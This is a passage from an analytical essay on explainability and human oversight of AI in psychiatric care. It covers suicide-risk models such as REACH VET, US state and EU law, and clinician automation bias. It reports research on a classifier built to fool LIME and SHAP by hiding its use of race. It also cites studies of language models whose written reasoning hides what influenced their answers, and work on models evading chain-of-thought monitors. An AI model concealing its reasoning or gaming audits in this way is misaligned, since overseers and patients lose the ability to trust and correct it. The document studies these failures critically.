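
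The values are also hard to calculate for larger models. With 61 factors there are more than two quintillion possible groups, so for most complex models the software has to estimate the values from a sample. The model also needs a value for every input, so when the software leaves out a factor, it has to put something in its place. It usually uses values from other patients. This can produce impossible patient records, such as one for someone who left a psychiatric ward last week but has never been in one.

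Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME is another attribution method, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that relied on race when it scored real people but switched to an irrelevant factor when it detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create. The explanations then often pointed to the irrelevant factor and concealed the use of race. A developer acting in good faith would not build such a model, but a hospital cannot rule out bias in a product it has bought just because the explanations show no sign of it.

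A more common problem is that researchers read attributions as causes. In *Explainable Predictive Model for Suicidal Ideation During COVID-19*, Bouktif, Khanday and Ouni (2025) trained a neural network to separate suicidal from non-suicidal Reddit posts, then used LIME and SHAP to "extract factors that cause suicidal ideation". These methods can only identify words that influenced the classifier. For example, someone who is already suicidal may write about lockdown because it is on everybody's mind.

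The way Bouktif and colleagues selected posts further weakens a causal reading. They kept 3,154 of 348,110 posts, using keywords such as "lockdown" and "quarantine" and filters for negative emotion and toxic language. They report that the important terms changed during the pandemic and conclude that the pandemic introduced new features that lead to suicidal tendencies. But posts selected for pandemic vocabulary would differ from earlier posts even if the pandemic had not affected people's mental health.

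### From explainability to understandability

Joyce and colleagues propose a more modest goal than explainability, which is that a clinician can understand the model. They define this "understandability" as transparency combined with interpretability.

One of their reasons is that "explainable" is used loosely in psychiatry. Clinicians also need some idea of how a tool turns inputs into outputs, so that they know when they can rely on it without checking everything it does. The need is greater in psychiatry because symptoms, causes and diagnoses are linked only probabilistically. Abnormal beliefs, for instance, may point to psychosis but can also occur in depression.

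Their framework divides a model into two steps. The model first turns the raw inputs, x, into a set of features, f(x), and then turns the features into an output, g(f(x)). The model is transparent if the inputs and features match the way people understand them, or if the relationships between them make clinical sense. It is interpretable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- People can follow the calculation from features to output.
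- The model's parameters have a clinical meaning, as odds ratios do.
- The presentation lets users explore how the output changes when the inputs change.

Logistic regression meets all three conditions. Joyce and colleagues also apply the framework to a study that tried to recognise obsessive-compulsive disorder from brain scans. Two of its neural networks worked directly on the scans and failed both tests. Another version first scored each brain region on how likely it was to be abnormal. A clinician could see which regions scored high, so Joyce and colleagues count this version as transparent. They also judge the study's presentation of its results to be interpretable.

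The condition about presentation matters most for complex models, and it is the easiest to satisfy. If a clinician changes "heavy drinking" from yes to no and the score falls, the clinician learns how the model behaves for this patient, but not why. This can still be more informative than a list of attributions. In the two-factor example, trying all four combinations would reveal the interaction that the Shapley values don't show. But with hundreds of inputs, nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of the combinations.

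Joyce and colleagues therefore want researchers to use complex models mainly to explore data. In one study of children's moods during a Greek lockdown, an opaque model performed best, and the researchers used SHAP to find out which inputs it relied on. Joyce and colleagues would then build a readable model from those inputs and check its performance. They acknowledge that using the same data to choose the inputs and fit the second model can make it look better than it is, so they would test it on new patients. For brain scans and other very large inputs, they would let an opaque component extract the features but use a readable model for the final step.

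At least for health records, readable models seem to miss few patients whom complex models find, so this advice has little apparent downside. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* (2023) used data on 25.8 million mental health visits by about 3.1 million people in seven American health systems. It compared logistic regression with random forests, neural networks and ensembles that could draw on 1,500 predictors. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen visit followed by suicidal behaviour above one that was not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

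All the models scored between 0.794 and 0.858. The ensembles did best, but beat a regression with 100 predictors by only 0.006 to 0.020. The results were similar across groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex. A regression with 100 predictors takes some effort to read, but anyone with the table of weights can check it.

The evidence is thinner for other kinds of data. *AI with insight* (Smrke, Klén and colleagues, 2026), the editorial for a collection of 11 articles, concludes that transparency and performance can coexist. One example is a model that screens for depression using only four features of a person's speech. The editorial describes the model's ability to tell depressed people from others as moderate, so it is a better example of transparency than of performance.

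### What outsiders found in REACH VET

The history of REACH VET is a useful test of what people can do with a published list of predictors. VA's researchers built the original model from patient records for 2009 to 2011. According to McCarthy, they included every VA patient who died by suicide and, for comparison, 1 percent of those who survived each month. Ronald Kessler of Harvard Medical School then helped shorten the list of predictors, which still included recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, depression and bipolar disorder. He told Government Executive that accuracy improves as variables are added, then levels off and eventually declines.

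In March 2024, Disabled American Veterans criticised the model for treating male veterans as the baseline and leaving out military sexual trauma, as Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) reports. Two months later, The Fuller Project's investigation *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) drew attention to the "divorced and male" term.

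Matthew Miller, VA's head of suicide prevention, told The Fuller Project that the designers had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but that it was not among the most powerful predictors. Divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women. A VA spokesperson later told Nextgov/FCW that being male had a positive value in the model, but denied that the model prioritised men, saying it prioritised whoever was at highest risk.

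As far as anyone outside VA can tell, this account of the model was truthful, but it did not settle the dispute. A variable's predictive power depends on whose deaths the model predicts. VA serves about 9 million people, a little over 800,000 of them women, according to The Fuller Project. About one in three women report military sexual trauma when VA screens them, compared with one in 50 men. A variable that mainly helps identify which women are at high risk may therefore add little to the model's overall accuracy, even if it matters a great deal for women.

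The data may also understate the effect of sexual trauma. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans pointed out that many survivors do not report it. A patient who has experienced sexual trauma but hasn't told VA appears in the records as someone who hasn't experienced it, which makes patients with and without sexual trauma look more alike than they are.

The critics could find the "divorced and male" term because the designers had included the interaction as a separate predictor. If VA had used an opaque model and published only Shapley values, those values would have split the effect between "divorced" and "male". Both would have looked like ordinary risk factors, and the different treatment of divorced women would have been much harder to see.

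The list of predictors could not show how many women at high risk the model had missed, and VA would not give The Fuller Project data on the selected patients without a formal freedom of information request. VA said it had tested the model for fairness across demographic groups, but an outsider would have had to trust that claim.

In September 2024, Senator Jon Tester introduced a bill that would have required VA to add risk factors weighted for women. VA was already revising the model and considering pregnancy, endometriosis, fibroids and ovarian cysts, along with sexual trauma and partner violence. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the designers of version 2.0 used data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019, and the new model finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups.

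The revision added the two factors critics had asked for, but it also replaced a regression with a less readable ensemble. Some of the improvement probably comes from newer data and better predictors, which VA could also have used in a regression. The comparison across seven health systems gives some reason to think a readable version would have done nearly as well, although VA's patients differ from those in that study.

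*Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* (2025) covers veterans involved with the criminal legal system. In 2021, the suicide rate among those in contact with VA's justice programmes was about 150 per 100,000, compared with about 40 for other VA patients.

Even a perfect explanation of a veteran's score would need to come with information about the model's accuracy. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (2025) found that 0.05 percent of the patients the model flagged (about one in 2,000) died by suicide in the period studied. The model missed 98.1 percent of the patients who died by suicide. Its accuracy was higher, but still low, when the researchers counted suicide attempts as well as deaths.

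These results partly reflect how rare suicide is and how short the list is. In the original research, patients in the top 0.1 percent died by suicide at 30 times the rate of VA patients overall. But a veteran who hears only that he is in the top 0.1 percent may well think his chance of dying by suicide is far higher than it is.

Published descriptions of the model disagree on the period its score covers. The retraining study gives the next 30 days, but *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (2026) gives the next 12 months. A clinician would have to find out which is right before telling a veteran exactly what his score means.

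The score also cannot show whether contacting the veteran will help. VA's 2021 evaluation found that patients in the programme attended more appointments and had fewer documented suicide attempts, but found no significant difference in deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) point out in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* that this analysis of deaths covered only six months. According to McCarthy's slides, their follow-up also found no mortality benefit.

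### When a language model gives its reasons

Language models raise a different problem, because they can produce an explanation for anything. If a clinician asks a model why it rated a message as high risk, it will write a fluent answer. But it generates this answer in the same way as any other text, and nothing in the process requires it to draw on the calculation behind the rating. The answer is often what a sensible person might have said to defend the rating, so it is plausible but not necessarily faithful to that calculation.

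Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can draw on the written reasoning. But things that don't appear in that reasoning can still influence the answer.

Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the model's input. For example, a service might use a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency. A man writes that he hasn't slept for days and has begun giving away his belongings. His record contains a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. The model rates his message as routine and gives his appointment next week as the reason.

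A researcher could delete the diagnosis and run the model again, repeating each version many times because outputs vary. If the rating usually rises to urgent, the diagnosis influenced the original rating and the explanation left it out. She could then restore the diagnosis and delete the appointment. If the rating stays the same, the appointment probably made little difference, even though the model gave it as the reason.

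Tests like this need care, since removing a diagnosis may also make the man look like a new patient. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied by task, from heavily to hardly at all.

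*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) was an early demonstration of unfaithful reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

Newer models with longer reasoning still have this problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both companies have since released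 models whose rates may differ.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025), by Katie Matton and colleagues, provides the closest evidence to clinical work. They used a second language model to change individual details in a question, such as a patient's symptoms, and measured how much each change affected the answer. They then compared the details that mattered with those the model's explanation presented as important. On medical exam questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. Some explanations also concealed the influence of a person's identity on questions designed to reveal social bias.

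That last result is particularly worrying for psychiatry, where a patient's diagnosis or background can already lead staff to discount what the patient says. A model that rates such patients as less urgent, and always gives a plausible clinical reason, would be harder to challenge than one that gives no reason.

Scott Emmons and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They argue that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. In their experiments, models that had to work through a difficult task in writing had trouble hiding what they were doing unless they had considerable help.

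This is less reassuring for counselling than for a task like planning a complicated course of medication. A model can probably produce a sympathetic reply to "I can't do this anymore" without any written reasoning, so any reasoning it does write may leave out whatever shaped the reply. Counselling replies are also harder to test than answers to exam questions. An exam question has a correct answer, and researchers can easily tell when a hint has changed the model's response. To tell whether a small change to a message has made a chatbot's reply slightly warmer or less cautious, they first have to agree on how to measure the difference.

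### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can study a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes about itself. As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train separate software to break these down into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or a disease. They work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. Then they can suppress or strengthen the feature and see whether the model's output changes.

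Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it gave a plausible explanation that did not match this calculation. It described the method children learn at school of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one.

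They also asked the model which other symptom it would ask about if a pregnant woman had severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. It chose vision problems. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active even though the prompt never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a different symptom. This is good evidence that the model used a possible diagnosis to choose its question, as a doctor would.

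Tracing a counselling reply in the same way would be useful, for example to find out whether a chatbot had registered a message as suicidal before it changed the subject. But Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It relies on a simplified copy of the model, which can miss part of what the original does. Even a short prompt can take a researcher hours to analyse, and a conversation with someone in distress may go on for weeks.

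Researchers can more easily measure broad changes in a model's behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues identified a pattern of activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Models often drifted from this role when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Keeping the activity within a normal range limited this drift and made the models' behaviour more stable.

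A developer could use a measure like this to detect that a long conversation with a distressed person was going wrong, perhaps before the replies became obviously harmful. It would not show why the chatbot wrote a particular sentence, or whether that sentence was good advice. Lu and colleagues could do this work because they studied models whose internal activity anyone can examine. With most commercial chatbots, only the company that runs the service can do that, so a clinic or regulator investigating a reply has to work from the text or ask the company for access.

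## How is human oversight supposed to supply both?

Human oversight relies on the clinician for both interpretability and accountability. She has to understand the software's output well enough to judge it, and then answer for what she does with it. Whether she can do either depends on what the software shows her and how her hospital organises her work.

In an invented case, a 34-year-old woman has spent ten days on a psychiatric ward after an overdose. She is sleeping again, she says she no longer wants to die, and her sister has offered to stay with her. Her psychiatrist plans to discharge her on Friday. The hospital's software, which scores every patient's suicide risk before discharge, puts her in the highest band.

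### What the psychiatrist needs

If the screen shows only "high risk", the psychiatrist cannot tell whether the score reflects something she has missed. Suppose the software also lists the main factors as the overdose and three admissions in the past year. She knows that two of those admissions were one stay, which the records system counted twice when the patient changed wards, so she can allow for the mistake. This part of oversight depends on interpretability, and the explanation has to be faithful as well as clear. If the admissions had hardly affected the score, she would wrongly conclude that the true estimate was much lower.

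She also has to know which outcome and period the score covers and how often it is wrong, or she can misread even a faithful explanation. In an American Psychiatric Association survey, 80 percent of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI, according to EIN Presswire's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*. The survey did not measure how competent those professionals are.

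Understanding the score is little help if the psychiatrist can't act on her own view. A hospital may formally leave the decision to her but make her justify it to a manager whenever she departs from the software. Keeping the patient on the ward would then be the easier choice, whatever she thought of the score. Accountability depends on her authority to overrule the software, because it is unfair to blame someone for a decision she could not have changed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it.

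Checking a score also takes time. Calling the sister and reading the old notes might take forty minutes, and a psychiatrist with eight patients to discharge before the weekend may not have that long for each. A better explanation would save her some of that time, but she would still have to make the phone call.

Finally, the psychiatrist has to write down what the score was, what she made of it and why she made her decision. The patient, the patient's family or an inspector can then ask whether her reasons were good. The hospital can learn from these notes too. If a dozen psychiatrists mention admissions that the records system counted twice, somebody can fix it. Without the notes, the hospital knows who signed the discharge, but nobody can find out whether she considered the score.

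Outsiders can't easily tell when one of these things is missing, because a psychiatrist's signature looks the same whether she examined the score carefully or clicked past it. Even a psychiatrist who has everything she needs may accept the output too readily, a problem known as automation bias.

### Human-in-reasoning and justified integration

In their European viewpoint of October 2026, Madeira and colleagues argue that oversight of this kind is often only symbolic. The psychiatrist remains legally responsible but in practice defers to the software, especially if the hospital has endorsed it and she is short of time. They want to replace the "human in the loop" with a standard they call "human-in-reasoning". The clinician would have to understand the output's purpose and limits, check whether it fits her patient, and record her reasons for relying on it or departing from it.

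Madeira and colleagues would require clinicians to give reasons both when they agree with the software and when they override it, at least for admission, discharge, compulsory care and suicide-risk assessment. If a hospital asks for reasons only for overrides, a clinician can agree with one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree, so a tired clinician has an incentive to agree.

Human-in-reasoning is part of a broader standard, "justified integration", under which clinicians should neither accept AI outputs routinely nor treat them as suspect from the start. It has eight practical requirements, which would apply to the discharge case roughly as follows:

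| Requirement | In the discharge case | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Staff know whether the developer meant the score to prompt a review or to guide the discharge decision itself | Developer and deployer |
| Model limits | Staff know how uncertain the score is and for which patients it works less well | Developer and deployer |
| Local validation | The hospital tested the software on its own patients before routine use | Deployer |
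| Patient fit | The psychiatrist considers whether this patient resembles the people in the developer's data | Clinician |
| Clinical coherence | She checks the score against the patient's history, her own examination and what the sister says | Clinician |
| Consent and transparency | The patient learns that software played a part, if this matters to her consent, her trust or her understanding of her care | Deployer and clinician |
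| High-stakes documentation | The psychiatrist records why she followed or overrode the score | Clinician |
| Audit and feedback | The hospital monitors accuracy, bias, alert fatigue, complaints and effects on coercion | Deployer |

Only three of the eight requirements fall on the clinician alone, while the hospital has a part in five. The clinician's duties also depend on what the other parties do. For example, the psychiatrist cannot judge whether her patient resembles the people in the developer's data if the developer has never described them.

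Madeira and colleagues propose both standards for professional guidance and future law. No European law requires justified integration by name, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to test how it would affect clinicians' reliance on AI, their paperwork and their patients.

### Disagreeing with the score

Suppose the psychiatrist corrects the number of admissions and the software recalculates the score. Because the overdose accounts for most of the score, it falls only slightly and stays in the highest band, and she still disagrees with it.

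Under justified integration, she would now look for anything she has overlooked that the score might reflect, and for anything she knows that the software had no data on. She calls the sister because the software had no data on her. The sister is happy to stay but has to go back to work on Monday, and the patient's first outpatient appointment is not until the following Thursday. The patient would be alone for most of three days, less than a week after leaving the ward.

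The psychiatrist still thinks another week on the ward would do more harm than good. She discharges the patient on Friday, brings the appointment forward to Monday, asks a nurse to call on Sunday and prescribes only a week's medication at a time. Her note might read: "Risk score high, mainly because of the overdose. Admissions overcounted. No current plan or intent. Sister at home until Monday, so appointment brought forward."

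The score was useful here even though the psychiatrist overrode it, because it led her to make a phone call that exposed a gap in the plan. If the patient attempts suicide the next week, a reviewer can use the note to judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the psychiatrist knew on Friday, although the note will not prove that the decision was right. The same standard would apply if she had kept the patient in. She would have to explain why this patient needed to stay, and a high score alone would not be an adequate reason.

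All this writing could make psychiatry more defensive, because clinicians who already worry about lawsuits may write their reasons mainly for a future court. Madeira and colleagues recognise that oversight could turn into paperwork that nobody has time for. They suggest short templates, audits of a sample of cases, protected time for review and a named person to deal with each alert. Administrative tools would need only verification and periodic audits. Smaller services could share expertise in buying software or get regional help with validation.

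However, templates that let a busy clinician record her reasons in ten seconds may also make it easy for her to record reasons she never had. If two hundred notes contain the same sentence about "clinical judgement", the hospital has complete records but little idea how clinicians reached their decisions.

Auditing what happens to patients is therefore at least as important as auditing notes. Madeira and colleagues argue that a slightly more accurate suicide-prediction tool may be clinically worse than a less accurate one if it leads to more unnecessary coercion in some groups. A hospital could only discover this by comparing detentions and lengths of stay before and after it introduced the tool, separately for different groups of patients.

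### State laws on AI in therapy

Several American states have written the clinician's role into law for psychotherapy. *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026), a comparison of these statutes by the law firm Sheppard, shows that they have little in common beyond the idea that AI should not pass for a therapist.

Illinois allows only qualified professionals to provide psychotherapy. A therapist may not let AI make independent clinical decisions, but she may use it to draft recommendations and treatment plans if she reviews and approves them. She may not use AI to detect a client's emotions or mental states, even if she reviews and approves the results. For example, she could not use software that labels a client's voice as anxious.

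Other states draw the line elsewhere:

| State | Offering AI therapy to the public | Therapists' own clinical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | Recommendations and plans allowed with review and approval; no detection of emotions or mental states |
| Maine | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | Recommendations and plans allowed with review and approval |
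| Rhode Island | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | AI may not determine recommendations or treatment plans, with limited exceptions |
| Vermont | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional | – |
| Colorado | Companies may not present AI as a therapist | Recommendations and plans allowed with review and approval |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI mental health chatbots or claim that AI can provide psychotherapy | Generally administrative tasks only |
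| Tennessee | Companies may not present AI as a therapist | – |

Sheppard does not describe a rule on clinical use in Vermont or Tennessee. Colorado will also prohibit health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. Utah takes the opposite approach to Nevada and expressly permits mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI.

These differences explain why counts of states that "ban AI therapy" vary. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes all seven states in the table. But Tennessee restricts only what companies claim about their products, so a company could presumably offer the same chatbot there under a more modest description. According to Sheppard, only Nevada, of the seven, directly prohibits making the chatbots available. Adding the four states that reserve psychotherapy for qualified professionals brings the count to five. Laws on companion chatbots,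 which people use for company and not officially for treatment, are separate.

The states also disagree about whether a clinician's approval is enough to make an AI-drafted treatment plan acceptable. Colorado and Maine treat it as enough. Nevada generally keeps AI out of clinical work, which avoids the risk that therapists will approve outputs without reading them but also denies them any benefit from a good draft.

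### California's dispute over sign-off

California nearly joined Colorado and Maine. State Senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 903, passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), listed five things that AI could not do in psychotherapy, or in screening people for it, without a licensed professional's "review and approval":

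- make therapeutic decisions;
- communicate with patients as a therapist would;
- produce recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans;
- detect emotions or mental states;
- judge how urgently someone needed care, or what kind.

The bill's only exception was for software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared to talk to patients directly and that complied with federal privacy law. For that software, a regulator's check on the product would have sufficed in place of a clinician's check on each conversation.

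An earlier version of the bill, from June, was stricter and prohibited AI from detecting emotions or assessing urgency at all, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 903* (2026). By September, the bill allowed both with a professional's approval. This gave therapists more freedom but made approval the main safeguard, and the bill did not define what reviewing an output involved.

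The bill went further in protecting clinicians. If an employer required a professional to use a tool, she would not have faced discipline under the bill for a violation caused solely by a feature she could not control. The employer would have been responsible for deploying the tool lawfully and directing her to use it lawfully.

Organisations representing psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored the bill, along with the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Senator Padilla's office said AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but could not be the professional itself. Supporters argued that patients needed protection from inaccurate information and badly handled crises. The Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reports that they also wanted to protect licensed professionals from losing their jobs to AI. The union had recently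 complained to state regulators that the health provider Kaiser Permanente was using an algorithm to triage mental health patients.

The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association opposed the bill, as did business groups, so the health professions were divided. TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the Los Angeles Times that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools while every county in the state was short of behavioural health workers.

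The bill made an exception for simple questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire with nine questions and a maximum score of 27. Without anyone's prior approval, software could have asked a patient the questions, added up a score of 21 and sent it to a professional. But the software could not have used that score to move the patient up the waiting list until a professional approved the change.

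Newsom objected to this kind of requirement. In his veto message, which Sheppard quotes, he said the bill would limit clinicians' tools by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), another law firm's account, adds that he thought the definitions were so broad that they would harm legitimate tools not meant to replace psychotherapy. He invited the legislature to send him a narrower bill, and Padilla has said he will reintroduce the legislation.

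Opponents worry that a sign-off rule would cause delays. If a clinic screens 200 people a week and a professional spends ten minutes reviewing each result, the reviews take about 33 hours, most of one clinician's working week. At one minute each, they take a little over three hours, but the clinician can probably only glance at each result. Without extra staff, the rule is likely to either delay results or make the review a formality.

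This is a reason to choose carefully which outputs need approval, but it doesn't justify leaving all screening to software. A clinician who meets someone the software wrongly rated as urgent will soon notice the mistake, but someone wrongly rated as not urgent waits, and perhaps nobody looks at the case again for months. A narrower law could require approval before software lowers anyone's priority or turns them away, and leave the rest to regular audits.

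Newsom signed two related bills that take effect on 1 January 2027. Under AB 1979, health facilities, clinics and physicians must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. SB 503 requires developers to give deployers documentation on an AI system's training data, performance, bias and intended use, and requires deployers to monitor the system's effects. In the discharge case, SB 503 would help the psychiatrist's hospital judge how far to trust the software, and AB 1979 would confirm that the decision was hers.

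Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected that authority in practice. The bill would have prohibited employers from retaliating against workers for relying, or declining to rely, on a decision-support system in their professional judgement. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom thought the bill's "solely based on" standard of proof was impractical, and that the state's labour commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. The bill's civil liability section would have stopped companies from blaming a clinician's failure to override an output.

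Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that assigning judgement to the clinician doesn't settle what happens when she resists a system her institution has bought and wants everyone to use. Existing employment and professional rules may partly protect her. But a psychiatrist who overrides the software several times a month and then loses her job would still have to show that the overrides were the reason, and a labour official would face the same clinical questions that worried Newsom.

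### The American test for decision support

Federal law gives interpretability a different role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, which means that developers can sell it without the FDA's clearance or approval. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
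2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on the recommendation.

The fourth condition is a legal version of the first thing the psychiatrist needed. A simple regression that shows its inputs and weights has a good chance of meeting this condition, while a neural network that reports only "high risk" does not. An opaque model with a list of Shapley values falls in between, because the list describes the calculation but doesn't let the psychiatrist repeat it.

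The other conditions also exclude much mental health AI. A chatbot that advises patients directly cannot qualify, because it does not address a health professional. A relapse-prediction system that analyses heart-rate signals from a watch would probably fail the first condition, however well it explained its alerts. A product that fails the test can still be legal, but it may count as a medical device, in which case the FDA decides how strictly to regulate it. The agency explains its reading of the conditions in guidance, which it can revise without a new law.

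This arrangement reverses London's view that careful testing matters more than explanation. The Cures Act lets a developer avoid FDA review of its evidence if a professional can examine the basis of each recommendation. The reasoning is that a competent professional will notice a bad recommendation, much as she would notice bad advice in a textbook.

That assumption is weaker in psychiatry than in most of medicine. Our psychiatrist could review every factor behind the score and still not know whether patients with those factors attempt suicide at the rate the software predicts. She could learn that only from a study of many patients. The test also concerns what the software enables a professional to do, so software can pass it even in a hospital where no one has time to review the factors.

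### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers more of the steps by giving separate duties to developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. Madeira and colleagues explain that software is generally high-risk if it counts as a medical device or a safety component of one, and that software intended to predict relapse or support diagnosis clearly falls under the medical device rules.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks. It does not require developers to publish the model or explain it to patients.

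Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

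The psychiatrist in the discharge case would therefore have a legal basis for most of what she needs. Article 26 doesn't mention time, although a hospital could hardly claim to support her if she had two minutes for each patient. The Act is also weaker on recording reasons. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and a log might show that she opened the score at 14:10 and discharged the patient at 14:12. That would be good evidence that she had not thought about it for long, but it could not show why she disagreed with the score. Madeira and colleagues' documentation requirement would provide that record.

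The patient's own right to an explanation depends on how the law classifies the software. Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision, but only if the system is on a particular list in the Act. That list includes software that triages emergency patients but not medical devices as such. A patient whom software ranked in an emergency department could therefore have a right to an explanation that a patient on a psychiatric ward lacks.

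None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Many accounts, including Madeira and colleagues', give August 2026 as the main starting date, but an amending law known as the Omnibus has since postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

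Until then, European psychiatrists must rely on existing rules for medical devices and data protection, and on national law. Italy passed a law in September 2025 that treats AI in health care as auxiliary and affirms that humans are responsible for clinical decisions. Madeira and colleagues support the principle but warn that it may leave clinicians with most of the burden unless they have recourse when the software is defective or the hospital deployed it carelessly.

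## Do clinicians catch the system's errors?

Laws that leave the decision to a clinician rely on her to notice when the software is wrong. In experiments, clinicians catch some errors but miss many, and explanations have helped less than their supporters hoped. Few of these experiments concern psychiatry, and hardly any took place in a working clinic.

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads to what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A psychiatrist makes an error of commission if she detains a patient because of a high score, although everything else she knows suggests she shouldn't. She makes an error of omission if she fails to ask a patient about suicide because no alert appeared. Most of the experiments below concern errors of commission.

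### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) report an early psychiatric experiment in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They recruited participants in August 2019 and asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for the patients in 17 short written scenarios. Each patient had depression, had already tried one common antidepressant without success, and had a medical condition that made some drugs a poor choice.

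Five scenarios came with no advice. In the other 12, the clinician saw a recommended drug, along with a list of five options and predictions of whether the patient would stay on each one. The researchers had written the recommendations but presented them as the output of machine-learning models, and they deliberately made one in three wrong. For example, they recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines favour other drugs for such patients. They attributed each recommendation to a different model so that participants could not form a general view of how accurate "the system" was.

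Five specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). Each clinician's score was the specialists' most common rating for the drug she picked. Clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with recommendations. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself, nearly twice as high, but its recommendations did not raise the clinicians' average.

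Correct recommendations raised the average to 0.384, a difference that could be due to chance, while wrong ones lowered it to 0.299, a statistically significant drop. Correct recommendations were twice as common, so the small gain and the larger loss cancelled out in the overall result.

Automation bias was therefore only one of two problems. Bad recommendations did some harm, but most clinicians also made little use of good ones. Even if every recommendation had been correct, clinicians responding in the same way would have averaged only 0.384.

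Jacobs and colleagues also varied the explanation given with each recommendation. Some recommendations had none, and some had a placebo stating only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A feature-based explanation listed four items from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model. A heuristic explanation gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

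| Explanation | Average score, correct recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
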